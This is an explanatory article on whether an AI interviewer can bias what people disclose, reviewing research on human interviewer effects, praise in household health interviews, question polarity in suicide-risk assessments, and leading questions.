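# Can an AI interviewer bias what people disclose, even when it makes no decisions?

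## What it means for an interviewer to bias an answer

An AI interviewer is a program that asks a person questions and records the answers. Today it is usually built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It makes no decisions about the person; a doctor diagnoses the patient from the symptoms it collected, or a researcher draws conclusions from the opinions it recorded.

An AI interviewer may influence a decision it doesn't make, because whoever decides relies mainly on the answers, and answers depend partly on how an interviewer asks for them. Elicitation is everything an interviewer does to obtain an answer, including wording, order, tone, follow-up and feedback. The question is whether an AI's elicitation changes what people report, and whether any change makes their reports more or less accurate.

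Researchers have worried about this with human interviewers for about a century. "Contagious Bias in the Interview", published by the American statistician Stuart Rice in 1929, drew on interviews with some 2,000 applicants for charity in New York City. Twelve interviewers from social agencies had asked the men why they were destitute, and Rice compared the results of two of them. One explanation came from 11% of the men who spoke to one interviewer and 34% of those who spoke to the other. The interviewers also recorded their own view of why each man was poor, and there the gap was wider, at 29% against 73%. The differences fitted what Rice knew of each interviewer's predispositions, and he concluded that the interviewers had passed their views on to the men, who repeated them as answers.

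*Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a large research programme by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago, credits Rice with the first reported study of interviewer bias but calls the findings "uninterpretable". Rice gave results for only two of the twelve interviewers, and said that these two probably differed the most. His article did not give the form of the questions. It also offered no proof that the bias had passed from interviewer to respondent. The men may have said different things, or the interviewers may have heard similar things and written them down differently. Nobody had an independent record of why these men were poor, so even a cleaner study could not have shown which interviewer's results were closer to the truth.

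### The terms

Underreporting means leaving out something true, as when a patient who sleeps badly about two nights a week tells the interviewer that he sleeps fine. Overreporting means reporting something that is not true, as when the same patient says that he lies awake nearly every night.

An interviewer effect is a change in answers caused by who or what the interviewer is, or by how it behaves. If the patient would report two bad nights to a nurse but four to a chatbot, that is an interviewer effect, even if nobody knows the right number. Elicitation bias is a stronger claim, because it means that the way of asking makes people's reports differ systematically from the truth. If patients who average two bad nights report an average of four because the chatbot keeps telling them how exhausting it all must be, the chatbot has produced elicitation bias. A brusque interviewer who gets the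 same patients to report none has also produced it, in the other direction.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to the listener. The patient admits to the bad nights but doesn't mention the panic attacks that wake him, because he does not want to seem weak. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree regardless of the question. He says yes when the interviewer asks whether he is tired during the day, and yes again ten minutes later when it asks whether he feels rested. *Social desirability bias in qualitative health research* attributes this partly to effort, since agreeing takes less work than thinking an answer through. A leading question suggests or presupposes an answer through its wording, as when the interviewer asks "How long has the poor sleep been making you anxious?" when the patient has never mentioned anxiety.

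Interviewer effects can be large. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* examines an HIV self-testing trial in three Zambian border towns, where 16 carefully trained interviewers each conducted at least 60 interviews. Differences between the interviewers accounted for about a sixth of all the variation in answers, and almost a third for questions about psychological ill-health and violence.

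Those figures show that the interviewers differed from one another, but not which of them got the truth. *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interviewer variance, where interviewers pull answers in different directions, from interviewer bias, where they all pull the same way. Most research measures variance, because measuring bias usually requires a true value for comparison, which researchers rarely have. The lack of a true value is a bigger problem with an AI interviewer. If one program with one set of instructions conducts every interview, there are no other interviewers to compare it with, and a push in one direction reaches every respondent, so the answers could look consistent and still be wrong.

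### Where an interviewer can act on an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Suppose the question is "How often have you had chest pain in the past month?"

During comprehension, the person works out what the question means. Someone asked about pain may wonder whether tightness or heartburn counts. An interviewer who explains the term can clear up confusion, but can also widen or narrow what the person thinks of as pain.

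During retrieval, the search through memory, an interviewer can allow more time or offer a cue, such as asking about pain while climbing stairs. The cue may remind the person of a forgotten episode, but it may also lead them to relabel an ordinary bout of breathlessness as pain.

Judgment turns what the person remembers into an answer. For example, they might have three or four vague episodes in mind and have to reduce them to a number, or a word like "sometimes" or "often". A sympathetic remark about how frightening that sounds might push them towards "often". So might a probe, a follow-up question that asks for more detail or confirmation. "Only three times?", for instance, implies that three is too few.

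At the response step, the person has an answer in mind and decides what to tell the interviewer. Embarrassment, the wish to please, and the fear of consequences matter most here. The case for a warm manner is also strongest at this step, since warmth may help the person disclose something they already know to be true.

*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) lists misread questions, leading follow-up questions and a non-neutral manner among the interviewer behaviours that may affect answers. The traditional remedy is standardised interviewing, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written, follow up without steering, and record what the person said. Interviewers often depart from this method when questions are sensitive or difficult, which is when it seems to matter most.

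An interviewer can also bias an answer after the person has given it, by misinterpreting it. NORC describes a 1950 experiment in which 117 people, most of them with some professional interviewing experience, listened to two recorded interviews and coded the replies. An actor played a provincial isolationist in one recording and a well-read supporter of American involvement abroad in the other. Both characters gave the same lukewarm reply about how much the United States was spending on European recovery. Judges who were given the reply without the rest of the interview coded it as "about right". Among the listeners, 53% coded it as "too much" when it came from the isolationist, but only 9% did when it came from the other character. They had interpreted the answer to fit their impression of the speaker. A program that summarizes conversations could conceivably make the same kind of mistake,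 although anyone who keeps the transcript can check.

NORC found much less support for Rice's idea that interviewers pass their own opinions on to respondents. In a study of the 1948 presidential election in Elmira, New York, about 22% of respondents changed their preference to some degree between two interviews. Among those who met a Republican interviewer first and a Democrat second, 11% moved towards the Republican candidate and 10% towards the Democrat, so the switch of interviewer made no visible difference. Interviewers' own views did affect their work when the task was hard, as when they recorded long, winding replies or coded ambiguous ones. This is a reason for some caution about AI interviewers, because open conversations produce many long and ambiguous replies.

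### Why the number of disclosures cannot settle it

Disclosure means telling an interviewer something about oneself, whether or not it is accurate, so the number of disclosures doesn't measure their accuracy. In one early illness survey in NORC's review, more reported illness was treated roughly as a sign of better interviewing. By its estimate, enumerators missed about a third of the illnesses that a standard force of, say, teachers would have reported. In a related study in Baltimore, enumerators who scored higher on psychological and training tests also reported more illness. They may have found more true cases, but the count alone cannot show whether they did.

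Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a certain symptom. When a neutral interviewer asks, 60% of the people with the symptom and 5% of those without it report having it. When a warm interviewer asks, the figures are 75% and 10%, respectively.

| | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Have the symptom and report it | 120 | 150 |
| Have the symptom and do not report it | 80 | 50 |
| Do not have the symptom but report it | 40 | 80 |
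| Total reports | 160 | 230 |
| Share of reports that are true | 75% | 65% |

The warm interviewer collects 70 more reports, a rise of 44%. Thirty of the additional reports are true and 40 are false. So warmth has reduced underreporting but increased overreporting, and anyone who looks only at the total will see an improvement. Around 1970, researchers obtained a 25% rise in reported health items by having interviewers praise answers. That rise could in principle have been a similar mix of true and false reports.

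A third interviewer hears about the symptom from 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. This interviewer gets 230 reports, 190 true and 40 false. The total is the same as the warm interviewer's, but with half as many false reports and 10 missed cases instead of 50.

A total close to the true number of cases can also hide many errors about individuals. The warm interviewer's total of 230 is closer to the true 200 than the neutral interviewer's 160, so it is a better estimate of how common the symptom is. Yet the warm interviewer is wrong about 130 people and the neutral one about 120. NORC gives a real example from Britain's Royal Air Force, in which two psychiatrists in turn assessed each of 541 airmen. The first assessments found 397 cases of anxiety and the second 389; for depression, the figures were 50 and 51. Despite these nearly identical totals, the two psychiatrists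 gave different diagnoses to 19% of the men.

Which interviewer is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The warm interviewer misses 30 fewer cases than the neutral one but records 40 more false reports, so it is better if missing a case is more than one and a third times as bad as recording a false one. A doctor who reads the answers before a visit would probably prefer the warm interviewer for a symptom that might point to a heart attack, but probably not for a mild symptom that leads to expensive tests. This comparison requires knowing which reports are true, and nobody can tell that from the number of disclosures.

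### Two expectations about machines

People may speak more freely to a machine because they hold things back when another person might think less of them, and a program seems to remove that person. Older evidence is consistent with this. *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* finds that who the interviewer is seems to matter most for attitudes about traits such as race and for sensitive behaviour such as substance use. In a 1946 study of anti-Semitism in New York, which NORC reviewed, people expressed less prejudice to interviewers who looked Jewish, with a gap of up to 18.5 percentage points. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* cites evidence that interviewer effects are smaller by telephone than face to face, and mentions the conjecture that they shrink as visual cues disappear. A text chatbot has no face or visible ethnicity, and it can ask everyone the same question in the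 same words, which human interviewers often fail to do. But a patient who knows that a doctor will read the transcript still has a human audience.

A paper form cannot sound pleased or ask a follow-up question, so researchers removed much of the interviewer's influence when they moved sensitive questions onto forms. A chatbot that sympathises and probes may bring it back. *Interpersonal expectations* (Rosenthal, 1993) reviews evidence that experimenters who expected a certain result were more likely to get it, even when they thought they were treating everyone alike. In one school experiment, teachers were told that certain pupils, in fact a random fifth of each class, were about to bloom. Eight months later, those pupils had gained 0.30 standard deviations more than the rest on an intelligence test. Rosenthal suggests that teachers convey such expectations partly through warmth and more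 detailed feedback, which designers also add to make a chatbot pleasant to talk to.

The evidence for interviewers in particular is weaker. In 1942 two researchers gave five professional interviewers a partly false answer key for a memory test, and the results shifted with the key. NORC notes that two later attempts to repeat the finding failed.

The two expectations are largely compatible because they use different baselines. The first compares the machine with a person, and the second compares it with a form. A chatbot could easily get more truthful answers about drinking than a nurse does and also prompt more false reports of symptoms than a questionnaire does. It could do both with the same patient, by making him less embarrassed at the response step while its sympathetic remarks raise his estimate at the judgment step.

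## Household health interviews in which the interviewer praised answers

In the 1960s the US National Center for Health Statistics sent interviewers into people's homes to ask about their illnesses, visits to doctors and stays in hospital. People left out a great deal. In *Incentives, Motives, and Response Bias*, Cannell and Henson (1974) discuss three influences on such errors: how long ago the event happened, how much it mattered to the person, and how socially desirable it is. For example, someone might not report a mild bladder complaint from last winter because it was minor, embarrassing and months ago. Fienberg, Loftus and Tanur note in *Cognitive Aspects of Health Survey Methodology* that physicians face many of the same problems when they take a medical history.

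The National Center for Health Statistics commissioned researchers at the University of Michigan to find out why some people reported more than others. Observers sat in on interviews and recorded what the interviewer and respondent did. The researchers asked respondents the next day what they thought of the interview, and later asked the interviewers about their attitudes and expectations. *Effect of Some Experimental Interviewing Techniques on Reporting in the Health Interview* (1971), published by the centre, summarises the results. How well respondents reported was related to how they behaved in the interview, but had no detectable relation to their age, income, knowledge of the survey or feelings about the interview, or to the interviewers' attitudes. Respondents who elaborated, paused to think and asked questions reported more illness, but so did those who joked and chatted about other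 things. Active respondents also tended to have active interviewers.

An active interviewer may get people to say more, but a woman with many illnesses also has more to talk about and gives her interviewer more to follow up. The researchers tried to correct for such explanations, but observation alone could not show what caused what. They theorized that a household interview is so odd that people look to the interviewer for cues about how to behave. Interviewers normally learned to suppress these cues, but Kent Marquis and Charles Cannell, two of the Michigan researchers, decided to script them.

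### The first experiment with praise

Seven interviewers, most of them new to the work, questioned 429 white women in Detroit about their own health and that of one other family member, usually the husband. With 151 of the women, the interviewer responded to each reported symptom or illness with a scripted phrase of approval, such as "We're interested in that" or "That's the kind of information we need." Psychologists call this reinforcement because the approval is meant to encourage a behaviour by rewarding it. A comparison group of 143 women was asked about the same topics without approval.

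The praised women reported an average of 2.74 chronic and acute conditions of their own, 25% more than the comparison group's 2.20. They also reported 29% more symptoms. For the other family member, they reported 1.88 conditions, compared with 1.43.

Reports of symptoms rose most, proportionally, for those that students had rated as most embarrassing to admit, such as mental illness and venereal disease, where the average went from 0.80 to 1.24. Marquis and Cannell thought it more likely that something about the comparison interview had suppressed these reports than that approval had overcome shame. Reports of visits to doctors did not rise, and the interviewers had stopped praising answers by the time they asked about them, so the effect may not have outlasted the praise.

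Praise was also only one of several differences between the groups. In the praise interviews, the interviewers smiled, looked at the respondent, sometimes leaned towards her and used hand gestures. They asked wordier questions. They also told her at the start to report all her sicknesses, "no matter how small or unimportant they may be", which the comparison group never heard. That instruction could have raised the count by itself, because it gives a woman a reason to mention a stiff shoulder that she would not normally count as a condition.

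Marquis and Cannell did not check whether the additional reports were true. They wrote that the quality of the reports still needed evaluation, and they evaluated it in their next study.

### Checking the reports against physicians' forms

The follow-up, which Marquis and Cannell ran with André Laurent, appears in the National Center for Health Statistics' *Reporting Health Events in Household Interviews* (1974). It tested the effects of praise and wordy questions separately. A pilot study with 27 people had suggested that wordiness affected answers. When all the questions were short, people mentioned a health problem in reply to 29% of them. When the interviewer mixed in longer questions, the figure was about 39%, although the extra words added no information.

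The main study used four procedures, pairing short or long questions with praise or no praise. For example, a short question was "Hay fever?" and its long version was "What about hay fever? Have you had that?" The long interviews still contained some short questions. Interviewers smiled and made eye contact in all four procedures, so these behaviors no longer differed between the groups.

The women were white, aged 17 to 60, and belonged to a prepaid health plan in Detroit. All had visited one of its clinics between February and July 1968. The researchers chose many who were ill, so that 88% had at least one of 13 chronic conditions, including asthma, ulcers, arthritis and diabetes. Ten interviewers completed 404 interviews, a response rate of 90%, and each used all four procedures. The interviewers did not know that the researchers had medical information about the women.

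That information came from a form on which a physician had marked each of the 13 conditions as present, absent or unknown after the clinic visit. For each woman, let A be the number of conditions that both she and the physician reported, B the number that only the physician reported, C the number that only she reported, and D the number that neither reported. The researchers then calculated:

- underreporting = B / (A + B), the share of her recorded conditions that she left out
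- overreporting = C / (C + D), the share of conditions she did not have, according to the physician, that she reported anyway
- total error = underreporting + overreporting
- net bias = underreporting − overreporting

The researchers left out women who had none of the 13 conditions and analysed about 350 others in two groups, based on whether the women had finished high school.

| Procedure | Not finished: underreporting | Not finished: overreporting | Finished: underreporting | Finished: overreporting |
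|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, no praise | 38.7% | 14.3% | 44.3% | 9.1% |
| Short questions, praise | 22.5% | 11.3% | 57.5% | 6.9% |
| Long questions, no praise | 44.3% | 12.1% | 30.5% | 8.1% |
| Long questions, praise | 34.9% | 11.9% | 46.3% | 7.4% |

Praise reduced total error among the women who had not finished high school, from 0.53 to 0.34 with short questions and from 0.56 to 0.47 with long ones. It increased total error among the graduates, from 0.53 to 0.64 with short questions and from 0.39 to 0.54 with long ones. The effects of praise on underreporting and on total error were statistically significant in both groups. Long questions significantly reduced the graduates' errors and seemed to increase the other women's, though that increase could easily be due to chance.

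The researchers found no sign that women made up illnesses to earn more approval, which had been a worry. Overreporting was slightly lower with praise in all four comparisons, though none of the differences was significant. Praise did harm among graduates because they left out real conditions. With short questions, it cut the average number of conditions graduates reported from 2.08 to 1.59, while it raised the other women's average from 2.40 to 2.80.

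Whether praise made graduates less accurate depends on how one adds up the errors. Total error gives underreporting and overreporting equal weight, but a woman has far more chances to overreport because she lacks most of the 13 conditions. The study's averages imply that a typical woman had about two of them and lacked about eleven. On that assumption, a graduate who heard short questions without praise missed about 0.9 conditions and reported about 1.0 that her physician had ruled out. With praise, she missed about 1.15 and wrongly reported about 0.75, so her total was about 1.9 mistakes in both cases. With long questions, praise increased her mistakes only from about 1.5 to 1.7. By the same calculation, praise reduced mistakes from about 2.35 to 1.7 among women who had not finished high school and heard short questions.

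Praise seems to have made graduates more reluctant to say yes. That is worse if the aim is to find illness, but it may not be worse if false reports matter as much as missed ones. This interpretation is uncertain because it relies on the small drops in overreporting.

### How much weight the result can bear

The physicians' forms were not fully reliable. Some diagnoses were tentative, and up to six months passed between the form and the interview. For 88 patients, the researchers had forms from at least two dates, and a condition that appeared on either of two forms appeared on both only 61% of the time. They roughly estimated that this inconsistency alone could make completely truthful women seem to miss about 22% of their conditions, which is almost the same as the best result in the table, 22.5%. But errors on the forms should affect all four procedures about equally, so they cast more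 doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparisons between procedures.

More seriously, the researchers added schooling to the analysis only after an initial report had left it out. The study's figures imply that the effect of praise on underreporting differed between the two groups by about three times the standard error of that difference. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference in a comparison planned in advance. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, and people who analyze the same data in several ways will sometimes find a striking pattern by chance. Schooling was also not part of the sampling design, and some of the eight groups had fewer than 40 women.

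About half of the women had a second interview with the same procedure, usually two weeks later. Among those who had not finished high school, praise again went with fewer errors when questions were short (0.36 with praise, 0.57 without). Among high school graduates, praise made almost no difference with short questions (0.60 with, 0.62 without) and went with more errors only when questions were long (0.61 with, 0.37 without). None of these effects was significant in the smaller sample. The researchers warned that many of their findings rested on nonsignificant trends and that their sample was not typical of the United States.

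The study provides fairly good evidence that small changes in an interviewer's behaviour can affect accuracy, and that the same change may make some people's answers more accurate and others' less accurate. The effects of praise nearly cancel when averaged over both groups, so an analysis that ignored schooling would have shown almost no effect.

### Why schooling might matter

The National Center for Health Statistics report rejects the explanation that less educated women had more to gain from encouragement because they found it harder to recall their conditions. They and the more educated women had the same total error, 0.53, in the ordinary interview, which used short questions and no praise. The two groups also did about equally well under the procedure that suited each best.

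Graduates did seem to need to be surer than the others before they said yes. In the ordinary interview, net bias was 0.35 among graduates and 0.24 among the others, so graduates leaned further towards denying conditions they had. Someone who half remembers a doctor mentioning high blood pressure has to decide whether that counts. If she wants to be certain first, a longer question gives her time to search her memory, while immediate approval of an answer may cut the search short. Graduates may also have been more embarrassed about their conditions. The researchers cite a 1970 study by Phillips and Clancy in which people of higher status rated symptoms of mental illness as less desirable than people of lower status did.

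Another explanation concerns the relationship between the two women. All the interviewers had finished high school. The researchers suggested that when the respondent had not, the interview felt like a task that the interviewer was in charge of, and the respondent took approval as a sign that she was doing it properly. Two women of similar standing might slip into a friendly visit instead. Praise would encourage this, and the respondent would focus more on being agreeable than on giving complete answers. She might also find it condescending to hear "That's important" after each ailment.

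This second explanation led the researchers to write, about interviews between equals, "The more friendly the interview situation becomes, the worse the data become." But they had not measured how friendly the women found the interviews, and they called their explanations "highly speculative". Another Michigan researcher, L. Wood, ran small pilot studies that compared people by their ability to recall instead of their schooling, and got roughly similar results. Praise helped people with poor recall and hurt those who had good recall and already understood the task, but these results were not statistically significant.

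The study also could not show whether praise changed what women remembered or only what they were willing to say when unsure. If praise had only made the less educated women more willing to say yes, their false reports should have risen as they missed fewer conditions. Their false reports did not rise, which suggests that praise also helped these women search their memories. Graduates who were praised gave fewer yeses, both correct and false, which looks more like a change in willingness. The researchers did not collect data that could separate the two explanations, such as each woman's confidence in each answer.

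It is hard to say which group an AI interviewer's users would resemble. A chatbot that approves of every disclosure gives praise on much the same schedule as these interviewers did. But the explanation based on social standing makes no clear prediction about a program, because a program has no schooling for respondents to compare with their own.

### Whether more reporting is better reporting

The researchers judged the first praise experiment a success because it produced more reports, which they took as a sign of more accurate reporting. In one earlier comparison with a health insurance plan's records, people had failed to mention about 45% of their recorded chronic conditions. Other comparisons had found that people who reported their hospital stays or doctor visits more accurately also tended to report more health events in general. Counting reports therefore seemed a reasonable substitute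 when records were not available.

But most of the earlier comparisons were designed to detect underreporting. When researchers start from a list of known illnesses and count how many of them people mention, every additional mention counts as an improvement, and they learn nothing about illnesses that people report but do not have. Researchers could properly test the assumption that more reporting is more accurate with the 1968 interviews, because physicians had also marked which conditions were absent.

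Across the eight groups in the table, those that reported more conditions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Without the two groups that heard long questions and no praise, the correlation would have been 1.00. Graduates who heard no praise reported an average of 2.08 conditions with both short and long questions, but they missed 44% of their recorded conditions with short questions and only 31% with long ones. Comparing only the number of reports would have suggested that the wording made no difference.

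For individual women, the number of conditions reported was a much weaker guide to accuracy. Its correlation with total error was −0.24, so it accounted for less than 6% of the variation in accuracy between them. Women who reported more conditions missed fewer (a correlation of −0.47) but also reported more that their physicians had ruled out (0.74). Some of this is unavoidable, since every additional yes is either a true report or a false one.

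In the first experiment, praise raised the average number of symptoms reported from 5.23 to 7.42 among women who had not finished high school, but only from 5.07 to 5.51 among the others. If the follow-up is right about which women benefit from praise, much of the original 25% increase may have been real illness that women would otherwise have left out. This inference relies on a different sample, though, and the first experiment's instruction to report even trivial sicknesses could have added reports that no physician would confirm.

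### Warmth and rapport

This kind of praise depends on what the respondent says, whereas a warm interviewer may be just as friendly to someone who reports nothing. In 1971, Marquis and Cannell wondered whether general friendliness would have worked as well as praise. The National Center for Health Statistics report describes a later experiment on testimony in which Marquis, Marshall and Oskamp compared a supportive atmosphere with a challenging one. People enjoyed the supportive questioning more and thought they had done a better job, but their recall was no more accurate.

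This fits the early observation study, in which people's feelings about the interview were unrelated to how well they reported. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an AI interviewer, because users may believe that a friendly chatbot helped them give a fuller and more accurate account when it did not.

Carol Weiss's 1968 study of interviews with mothers on welfare found that rapport reduced accuracy when the interviewer and the respondent had similar social status. Praise had a similar effect among the Detroit graduates, and the Michigan researchers cited Weiss's finding to support their explanation. This treats praise as a form of rapport, but the testimony experiment suggests that the two may work differently.

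In household interviews about car accidents, people reported less accurately to interviewers with an impersonal style than to those with a professional one. It may therefore be more useful to compare kinds of engagement, such as interest in the task and affection for the person, than to use a scale from cold to warm, which would mix them up. *Interviewing Style and Respondent Behavior* (Dijkstra, 1987) compared a personal style with a formal one in a field experiment, and measured accuracy, social desirability, relevant information and irrelevant information separately. Measures like these can show when an interviewer gets people to say more but nothing more useful, which the early counts of behaviour and illness could not.

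In another Dutch project, six interviewers used three styles: formal, empathic and intimate. The formal style tended to produce less complete answers. The intimate style made respondents more likely to agree with sentiments the interviewer expressed. Interviewers can reveal their sentiments more easily when asking for opinions than when asking about hay fever. Language models that probe people's political views also make approving comments.

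## How the wording of a clinical question changes the answer

The Detroit interviewers praised answers women had already given, but an interviewer can also steer an answer in advance, through the question. For *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) filmed mental health clinicians in an English emergency department assessing people who had come in with suicidal thoughts or after harming themselves. Patients disclosed self-harm, or thoughts of it, in reply to 8% of the questions that invited a "no" and 65% of those that invited a "yes".

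The films covered 46 assessments, with 45 patients and 23 clinicians. The researchers picked out the 55 questions clinicians used to first raise current thoughts, plans or future risk. Nine were open, such as "What are your thoughts about wanting to die?" The other 46 were closed, or yes-or-no, questions, and the researchers coded which answer each one invited. They sorted the replies into disclosures, denials, non-answers such as "I don't know", and replies that resisted the question, as when a patient said he couldn't guarantee that he would not try again.

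The grammar of a closed question invites a particular answer, a property called polarity. "Are you feeling suicidal?" invites the patient to confirm that he is, and "Not feeling suicidal?" invites him to confirm that he is not. The words "any", "ever" and "at all" also lean towards no, because they are normally used in negative statements. People say "I don't have any plans" but not "I have any plans", so "Do you have any plans to harm yourself?" leans towards no, although it looks neutral. The invited answer has to be judged by its meaning, because "Are you gonna be okay overnight?" invites a yes that means no self-harm. McCabe and colleagues argue that every yes/no question leans one way or the other.

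A question that leans toward one answer can affect the reply because agreeing is easier than disagreeing. A patient who hears "No thoughts of harming yourself?" can confirm it in one word. A patient who does have such thoughts must contradict the clinician about something many people find shameful, and may fear being admitted to hospital or having their children removed. This is close to acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes", except that here the agreeable answer is "no".

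When asked no-inviting questions, patients in the films often answered late, looked away or played the matter down. One man stayed silent for some time, broke eye contact and then admitted to only "a few" thoughts. Of the 20 patients who denied self-harm in reply to a no-inviting question, 7 showed several signs of disengagement, such as a flat voice or a turned-away body, compared with 1 of the 9 who denied it in reply to a yes-inviting question. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the denials were halfhearted.

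### Why the wording may reflect the patient

The paper gives the counts behind the 8% and 65% as 2 of 26 and 12 of 20, but 12 of 20 is 60%. The 12 may be a misprint for 13, which would give 65% and fit the significance level reported beside the counts. With either count, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The link between wording and answers is still only a correlation, because the clinicians chose their own words. A clinician who has read the notes and talked to a patient for half an hour may well ask "Are you feeling suicidal?" if the patient looks desperate, and "No thoughts of doing it again?" if the patient seems to have recovered. Those two patients would give different answers even if the wording had no effect. The topic of the question could also matter. Nineteen of the 55 questions were about current thoughts and 13 were about plans. More people have suicidal thoughts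 than plans, so if clinicians used "any" more often when they asked about plans, that would widen the gap. The researchers also had no independent record of what patients were thinking, and some of the denials were surely true.

McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, provide better evidence on whether doctors fit their words to the patient. They reviewed films of 319 psychiatric outpatient appointments in the UK and found 83 occasions when one of 35 psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts. Most of the patients had schizophrenia. All 83 questions were closed, and 75% invited a no.

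| Patient's reply | Question invited "no" (62) | Question invited "yes" (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 41 (66%) | 9 (43%) |
| Yes | 6 (10%) | 8 (38%) |
| A longer account, neither yes nor no | 15 (24%) | 4 (19%) |

Researchers or the patients themselves had separately rated the patients' symptoms. Doctors were not significantly more likely to use a yes-inviting question with patients whose ratings suggested more suicidal thinking. This is weak evidence against the idea that doctors were adjusting their wording to the patient. Only about 16 of the 66 rated patients were in the more suicidal group, so the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency. And for patients with schizophrenia, the rating was a general depression item that included suicidal thoughts but didn't measure them alone.

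The psychiatrists' wording looks more like habit. Twenty-four always used no-inviting questions, seven always used yes-inviting ones, and only four varied. But the psychiatrists asked between two and three questions each on average, so "always" often refers to only one or two questions.

The table shows that no-inviting and yes-inviting questions are associated with different answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. McCabe and colleagues conclude that no-inviting questions bias patients towards denial, whereas yes-inviting questions do not bias them towards admission, because replies to the yes-inviting questions split almost evenly, with nine noes and eight yeses. That split doesn't establish their conclusion. It would be unbiased only if about half of those patients were suicidal, and only about a quarter of all patients were rated as belonging to the more suicidal group.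 Nobody asked a neutral question for comparison, and the researchers say no neutral yes/no question exists.

The case for yes-inviting questions about suicide rests instead on what happens after a wrong answer. The psychiatrists asked more when patients said yes and moved on to another topic when they said no. Further questions can therefore correct a false "yes", while a false "no" ends the enquiry. Even patients who gave neither answer could end up with a "no" on the record. One woman, in tears, said "at the moment I would like it all to stop sometimes". Her psychiatrist rephrased the question several times and moved on after she confirmed that she had never done anything to harm herself.

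*Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review by Saini, Hunt and colleagues (2024), includes a randomised trial of 443 patients with signs of depression. The trial found no evidence that screening for suicidal thoughts made people more likely to feel that life was not worth living, although many professionals worry that asking about suicide could encourage it. The trial did not compare different ways of asking.

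Doctors also word questions on other subjects in ways that favor a "no". Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, call this habit "optimization", which means phrasing questions so that the easy answer is the healthy one. With a patient who has a cold, doctors tend to ask about expected symptoms positively ("Does your throat hurt?") and about rare, serious ones negatively ("You're not coughing up blood, right?"). The wording is a sensible guess at what the patient will say, but it most discourages patients from reporting the symptoms that are most dangerous to miss. A chatbot trained on human text may well have picked up the same habit.

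Patients and parents do not always give the answer that a question's wording suggests. When a doctor asked whether a boy was coughing "a lot", his parent replied, "Not a lot but it sounds deep." According to Stivers and Tate, this sort of nudge from parents is associated with more inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, so resisting the suggested answer does not always lead to a better decision.

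### A trial of "something" and "anything"

A doctor's wording can reflect what the doctor already suspects, so someone else has to choose the words to test the effect of wording alone. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) did this in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania and 224 of their patients, who had come about an acute problem. Before the visit, each patient filled in a survey that asked what they wanted to discuss.

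Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask in later visits, after the patient had described the main problem. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other replaced "anything" with "something", which favours a yes answer. A concern counted as unmet if the patient had listed it beforehand and the doctor did not address it.

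According to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a US government summary of the trial, 37% of patients with more than one concern left the ordinary visits with a non-trivial concern unmet. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else", and 53% said yes when asked about "anything else". Compared with the ordinary visits, asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns. Asking about "anything else" had no statistically detectable effect, although textbooks on medical interviewing recommend it. Neither question made visits longer.

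Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the films. A doctor assigned the "something" question had to ask it of both talkative and quiet patients, whatever the doctor suspected. Patients with a second problem were therefore about as likely to hear one wording as the other, so a difference in their answers probably came from the wording. Some doubt remains because the researchers randomised doctors, not patients, and with only 20 doctors, the more attentive ones could have been assigned the same question by chance.

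The trial also allowed a partial check on whether patients' answers were accurate. Patients wrote their lists before the doctor spoke, so a "no" from someone who had listed two concerns was usually underreporting. If the word "something" had led patients to invent problems, doctors would have heard more concerns that were not on the lists, but neither question had that effect. In this trial, unlike in much of the research on interviewers, more disclosure does seem to have been more accurate disclosure.

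The same may not be true of symptoms. People generally know whether they came with a second problem to discuss, but "some tiredness" is much vaguer, and almost anyone could say yes to it. A question about tiredness that invites a yes might therefore add many reports that mean little, and this trial could not have detected that. It is also a single trial. Heritage and Robinson (2011) wrote in *'Some' vs 'any' medical worries* that they knew of no earlier systematic study of this kind of grammatical preference.

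### Questions that take something for granted

Polarity affects how easy it is to say yes or no, but some questions assume the yes without asking for it. "How often do the headaches wake you?" makes sense only if the person has headaches that wake them, a condition the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus calls a presupposition. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, suggests that people use the presupposition to decide where in memory to look. Someone who hears the question would start searching for nights when a headache woke them, without first checking whether one ever did. They may count a night when they woke for some other reason and happened to have a headache. If headaches never wake them, the correct answer is "They don't", but to give it they would have to reject the question.

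A presupposition can be subtle. Loftus cites a 1973 experiment in which people who were asked "How tall was the basketball player?" guessed about 79 inches on average, while those who were asked "How short?" guessed about 69. "How short" implies that the player is short, whereas "how tall" implies nothing about height.

Her own example is an unpublished study in which 40 people answered questions about headaches in what they believed was market research. Some heard "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" and reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week. Others heard the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently" and reported an average of 0.7. A doctor might well treat a patient who reports nine or ten headaches a month differently from one who reports three.

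The words "if so" left people free to say no, so neither version strictly presupposed headaches. But "frequently" implies that a high number would be a normal reply, and "occasionally" implies a low one. Hearing "frequently" may also have led people to count mild aches that they would otherwise ignore. The statistical test covers all 40 people, so the "frequently" group's higher average can't be explained by people with few headaches answering no and dropping out of the group.

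The study was small, and nobody kept a headache diary, so either average could be the more accurate one. The wording could also distort people's memories, which would do more lasting harm than a wrong answer. Loftus's experiments with filmed accidents suggest that people can later remember things that a misleading question only implied.

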